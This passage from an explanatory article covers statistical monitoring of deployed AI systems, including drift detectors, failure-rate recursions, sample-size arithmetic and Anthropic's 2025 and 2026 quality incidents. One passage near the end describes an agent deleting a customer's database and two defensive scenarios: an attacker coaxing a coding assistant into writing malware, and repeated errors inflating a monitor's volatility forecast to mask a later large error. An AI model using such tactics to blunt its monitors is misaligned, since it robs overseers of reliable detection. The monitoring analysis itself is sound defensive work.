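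Their monitor estimates when a change might have occurred and trains a classifier to distinguish texts from before and after that point. It then scores the next text and subtracts the average score of a fixed *calibration set* of texts from before any change. If the new text scores 0.9, the calibration average is 0.5 and the stake is 0.5, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 1.2. The monitor uses the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, so it limits how often false alarms occur on average, not the chance of ever having one.

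The classifier can work from *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, or from yes-or-no questions that a language model proposes. In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned a restaurant's atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. The monitor that used questions learned to check whether a review mentioned the atmosphere. It detected the change faster than the other practical monitors and only slightly slower than one that was given the true direction of the change. A monitor with a fixed measure, based on sample texts about atmosphere, was surprisingly slow, which shows how hard it is to specify a good measure even for an expected change.

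The guarantee on false alarms becomes exact only as the calibration set grows, and a set that is unrepresentative by chance makes every comparison slightly wrong. But in streams without a change, 30 calibration texts were enough to keep the average time to a false alarm at or above its target. The proof also assumes that the texts are independent. A clinic's notes from one flu season resemble one another, much as volatile days cluster in markets, so an ordinary winter could set off the alarm.

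Zhou and colleagues also tested the monitors on an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco. They used the rheumatology department's drafts and clinicians' edits from the 60 days before and after a known update to the scribe's model. All the adaptive monitors detected the update much faster than the fixed ones. This time, the version with embeddings and a combination of the two versions were fastest, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the notes.

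The monitor did not need labels for whether each note was correct, but its alarm could not show whether the update was harmful. The questions it had learned were more informative, showing that clinicians restructured drafts and removed redundant text less often after the update. Many of the rheumatologists also said that the notes had improved.

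## Monitoring systems that do not forecast numbers

A bike-rental forecaster makes one numerical error a day, which is the kind of data GARCH needs. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong. A language model's answer can be partly right, and an agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as repairing a program) can finish its task but delete the wrong files on the way. Someone has to turn these results into numbers before using any of the earlier methods.

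### What could replace the forecast error

An operator can compare some outputs with known correct answers. If a classifier states probabilities, a common measure is the *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.01 for a probability of 99%, 0.69 for 50% and 4.6 for 1%, so a confident mistake adds much more to the loss than an uncertain one. For a language model, the operator can ask the same test questions every day. This keeps the difficulty constant but misses faults that affect only some real users or only the kinds of request that the test leaves out.

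A second language model can grade live outputs. Zhou and colleagues describe this as the most common way to monitor for drift. The grades cover real use and are available almost immediately. But the grading model may miss mistakes it would have made itself, and updating it can change the grades even when the monitored model has not changed.

User corrections include complaints, repeated questions and edits to a draft. They miss errors that users don't notice and cases where users give up without complaining. They are still valuable because automatic monitors miss many problems. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Almost half of the generative-AI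 services were still in development or preview, which probably explains part of the gap.

For an agent, the natural measure is whether the task failed. For a coding agent, that can mean whether its work passes the project's tests. Test results miss damage that the tests don't check for, and an agent that needs hours for each task produces few results a day. The steps within a task give more data, but they are not independent evidence, because one early mistake can spoil all the later steps.

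### Pass or fail leaves no separate volatility

Let y be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and let p be the probability of failure. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, y² is always equal to y, so the average of y² is also p. The variance is therefore

p − p² = p(1 − p).

When each output is graded only as pass or fail, the failure rate p determines the variance, which is p(1 − p). The variance is 0.0196 at a failure rate of 2% and 0.0384 at 4%, so a variance model adds no information once the operator knows the failure rate. The variance can also fall as the system gets worse, as it does from 0.25 to 0.09 when the failure rate rises from 50% to 90%. Log losses and grades on a ten-point scale can have volatility that their average does not determine.

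The part of GARCH that carries over is the recursion. Bykhovskaya and Meddahi (2026), in *Generalized Autoregressive Multivariate Models*, apply it to the probability of an event instead of the variance of an error:

p_t = ω + a·y_(t−1) + b·p_(t−1).

None of the coefficients can be negative, and ω + a + b cannot exceed 1, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1. If a + b is below 1, the long-run failure rate is ω/(1 − a − b), the same formula as GARCH's long-run variance.

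With ω = 0.001, a = 0.05 and b = 0.90, the long-run failure rate is 2%. If the current failure probability is 2%, a failure raises it to 6.9% for the next response, and a second failure in a row raises it to 11.3%. A success lowers it from 2% to 1.9%. The half-life is 13.5 steps, as in the worked GARCH example. Like GARCH, the model does poorly after a lasting change. If the true failure rate doubles to 4% and the coefficients stay the same, the forecast averages only 3%.

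An operator who counts failures by the hour can use a related model, the *Poisson autoregression*. The expected count for the next hour is

λ_t = ω + a·N_(t−1) + b·λ_(t−1),

where N_(t−1) is the number of failures in the last hour. With ω = 0.4, a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, the long-run average is four failures an hour, and an hour with ten failures raises the forecast from 4 to 5.8. Bykhovskaya and Meddahi prove that the total count approaches a model of this kind when many parallel series each fail rarely and influence one another.

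They also write a version that keeps the series separate. The probability of an event in each series depends on that series' last result and on the fraction of all series that had an event. They tested it on large daily falls in S&P 100 stocks from 2012 to 2025. The version with separate coefficients for each stock forecast better than one calibrated from the total count. For an AI service, the series could be servers, regions or types of request.

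### Failures at irregular times

Serious failures may be too rare to count by the hour. Engle and Russell (1998), in *Autoregressive Conditional Duration*, model the waiting times between events instead. If x_i is the wait before event i and ψ_i is its expected length given the earlier waits, then

x_i = ψ_i·ε_i and ψ_i = ω + a·x_(i−1) + b·ψ_(i−1),

where ε_i is a positive random draw with an average of 1. This is the GARCH recursion with waiting times in place of squared errors. A short wait makes the model expect another short one.

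Suppose an agent has a serious failure every 10 days on average, with ω = 1, a = 0.2 and b = 0.7. If the next three failures each come two days after the previous one, the expected wait falls from 10 days to 8.4, then 7.3, then 6.5. With these values the recursion reacts slowly, and it updates only when a failure occurs.

Engle and Russell developed the model for trades on a stock exchange. Their 1994 working paper, *Forecasting Transaction Rates*, shows that a very simple version accounts for the correlation between successive waits between trades in IBM shares, and that the waits cluster more than a fixed daily pattern would explain. An AI service has busy hours too, so its operator could measure each wait in requests instead of hours. Otherwise, shorter waits during the morning rush would look like a deterioration.

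Another option is a *Hawkes process*, in which every event temporarily raises the rate of further events. This suits systems in which one error causes another. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study the vision systems of autonomous vehicles in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*. A noisy camera image can cause the next stage to miss a car, and the stage after that then gets the car's position wrong. The log doesn't record whether a stage made an error itself or inherited it, so their model estimates the probability of each. They tested it on simulated driving with injected errors. An agent that builds on its own earlier steps may produce similar bursts of errors, but each burst should end with the task.

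### How many graded answers it takes

Suppose a company grades 200 randomly chosen responses an hour from a language model that fails 2% of the time. If failures are independent, the standard error of the hourly failure rate is

√(0.02 × 0.98/200) = 0.0099,

or about 1 percentage point. If the true rate doubles to 4%, it has moved by only two standard errors. The company should expect eight failures an hour instead of four, but a model that still fails 2% of the time has eight or more in about 5% of hours, which is more than once a day.

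Pooling several hours of data reduces the noise. The last column below gives the chance that the measured rate is more than three standard errors above 2% when the true rate is doubled for the full period.

| Hours pooled | Graded responses | Standard error, in points | Chance of detecting 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.99 | 28% |
| 4 | 800 | 0.49 | 79% |
| 8 | 1,600 | 0.35 | 98% |
| 24 | 4,800 | 0.20 | nearly 100% |

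Eight hours of data are enough to be nearly certain of a lasting change, but by then users have had eight hours of worse answers. Pooling also hides short spells, since one hour at 4% raises a 24-hour average from 2% to less than 2.1%. A recursion has the same trade-off because it also pools hours. An exponentially weighted average with a weight of 0.6 on its previous value is about as noisy as a plain average of four hours.

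Real monitors use thresholds like these. Chen and colleagues describe one that raises a high-severity alert when more than 4% of a service's calls to other services fail within 60 minutes. If a service made only 200 calls an hour and 2% normally failed, this rule would raise a false alarm about every two days and would detect a true failure rate of 4% in only 41% of hours. A large service makes far more calls, so its alerts are much more precise. The service can also count failed calls automatically, whereas each graded answer costs money.

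The estimate is less precise than it looks when several grades come from the same conversation. If the 200 responses come from 40 conversations of five responses each, and failures within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large as for independent responses, and the standard error is about 1.5 points.

### Do AI failures cluster in time?

A model in which failures predict further failures is worth fitting only if failures actually do so. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this for language models in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 a long series of reasoning benchmark tasks in one conversation and coding tasks in another, so that earlier answers remained in the context. They then fitted statistical models in which the success rate depends on an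 unobserved state. To choose the number of states, they fitted each model to the first 70% of the answers and measured how well it predicted the rest.

For Claude on reasoning tasks, the selected model had three states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. The expected duration of each state was between 16 and 45 tasks. GPT-5.2 on coding also appeared to have several states. In the other two cases, a single-state model predicted best, so there was no sign of clustering.

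The evidence is slight even in the two positive cases. For Claude, the three-state model gave the remaining answers only about 1.2 times the probability that the one-state model gave them, and for GPT-5.2 about 1.3 times. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also shuffled Claude's reasoning results at random, which destroys any real clustering, and refitted the three-state model. If clustering had caused the wide uncertainty about Claude's reliability, the uncertainty should have shrunk, but it grew slightly. They add that sessions built from benchmarks are not direct evidence about real conversations.

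In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) found strong weekly and monthly patterns in service failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. An operator can predict these patterns from a calendar, and they concern the service's availability, not the quality of its answers. In Chen and colleagues' data, 19.7% of the severe incidents cleared up without a repair, somewhat as a burst of volatility subsides on its own, but most needed someone to change or restore something.

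No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether a deployed language model's wrong answers cluster in time. Operators can check for clustering in their own records by comparing the failure rate just after a failure with the rate just after a success, separately for each type of request.

### Claude's degraded answers in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure worsened some answers from its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), one sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, another was a misconfiguration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third disrupted the step in which the model picks its next word.

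Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one fault in Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater impact from 29 August. It dates another, which affected several models, from 26 August to 5 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went wrong in the worst hour, on 31 August.

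Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to the company's explanation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Detailed reports from users helped Anthropic identify the faults.

A GARCH-type monitor fed those evaluation scores would not have helped, because the scores looked ordinary. Grading live answers might have helped, depending on how often the affected answers failed. Suppose the company had graded 200 Sonnet 4 responses an hour, the normal failure rate was 2%, and the fault affected 1% of requests in early August. If half of the affected answers failed, the overall failure rate would rise to about 2.5%, and the company would have had an even chance of noticing after a day and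 a half. If only 10% of them failed, it would have needed almost two months for the same chance, longer than the fault lasted.

If half of the affected answers failed, the same monitor would have recorded about 19 failures an hour at the peak on 31 August, instead of 4. An alarm that day would have come several days before the fix, but almost four weeks after the fault began. A fixed threshold would have worked as well as a recursion.

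The location of the failures would have been more helpful than their timing. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to return to the same faulty server. Suppose the bad 1% was one server in a hundred. The 200 grades an hour then include two from each server, so after about two days the company has 100 from the faulty one. Even if only 10% of its answers fail, it has about 10 failures, compared with 2 for a healthy server. The separate-series model of Bykhovskaya and Meddahi could use this difference between servers, but a model of the total count could not.

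A similar episode followed in 2026, this time in the coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the software:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a bug that repeatedly erased the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for more than an hour. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
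- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which it removed on 20 April.

At first, the complaints were hard to tell from "normal variation in user feedback", and neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its own use of the tool reproduced the problems. Broader evaluations later showed that the instruction to be brief caused a 3% drop. If that drop was from an 80% success rate to 77%, a company would need to run about 3,400 tasks before the change and another 3,400 different tasks after it to have an even chance of seeing a difference of at least three standard errors. Running the same tasks both times would reduce that number.

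Each of these changes had a known release date, so the operator can compare graded answers from before and after each release. This is a more direct test than waiting for failures to accumulate, and it identifies which change to reverse.

### Failures that recent errors do not predict

A severe failure may occur without smaller ones before it. An agent can complete thousands of routine tasks and then delete a customer's database because it misread one unusual instruction. If such a failure occurs once in 100,000 responses, a company that grades 200 an hour will wait three weeks on average to see one. Near misses, such as a dangerous command that a permission check blocked, are more common and may give some warning, but the operator has to show that they precede serious failures. Deliberately testing dangerous situations is a better use of effort than recording ordinary errors for longer.

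An attacker can misuse a system without raising its measured errors. Someone who persuades a coding assistant to write malicious software may get a program that works perfectly and earns a high grade for quality. An attacker can also cause repeated errors to raise the monitor's volatility forecast, so that a later large error looks less unusual. If the attacker causes an error of 3 at every step, the GARCH model from the worked example settles at a forecast standard deviation of about 2.5. An error of 6 is then 2.4 standard deviations instead of 6. A fixed limit on the raw errors prevents this second attack, because the recursion cannot raise that limit. The first attack requires a separate check for harmful content, with random audits.

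If users start sending harder requests, the overall failure rate rises and the model can appear to have got worse. Suppose a model fails on 1% of easy requests and 6% of hard ones. When hard requests make up 20% of the total, the overall failure rate is 2%. When they make up 60%, it is 4%, even though the model has not changed. Tracking the failure rate separately for each type of request avoids this mistake, provided that the types are narrow enough and each has enough graded answers. The overall rate still matters to the company, because users are getting bad answers twice as often.

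Acting on an alarm changes the data that follow. If the company in this example sends all hard requests to its staff, the measured failure rate drops from 4% to 1% and the alarm stops. Someone might conclude that the model is reliable again and send the hard requests back to it, which would set off the alarm again. To avoid this, the company can have the model keep answering a random sample of the hard requests and grade those answers without showing them to users.

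Users may also change what they ask according to how well the model has been doing, as Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note. If they stop giving it difficult work after a bad week, its failure rate will fall even though nobody has fixed it. An operator should therefore track how many requests of each type arrive, since a sudden drop in the hard ones may mean that users noticed the problem before the monitor detected it.
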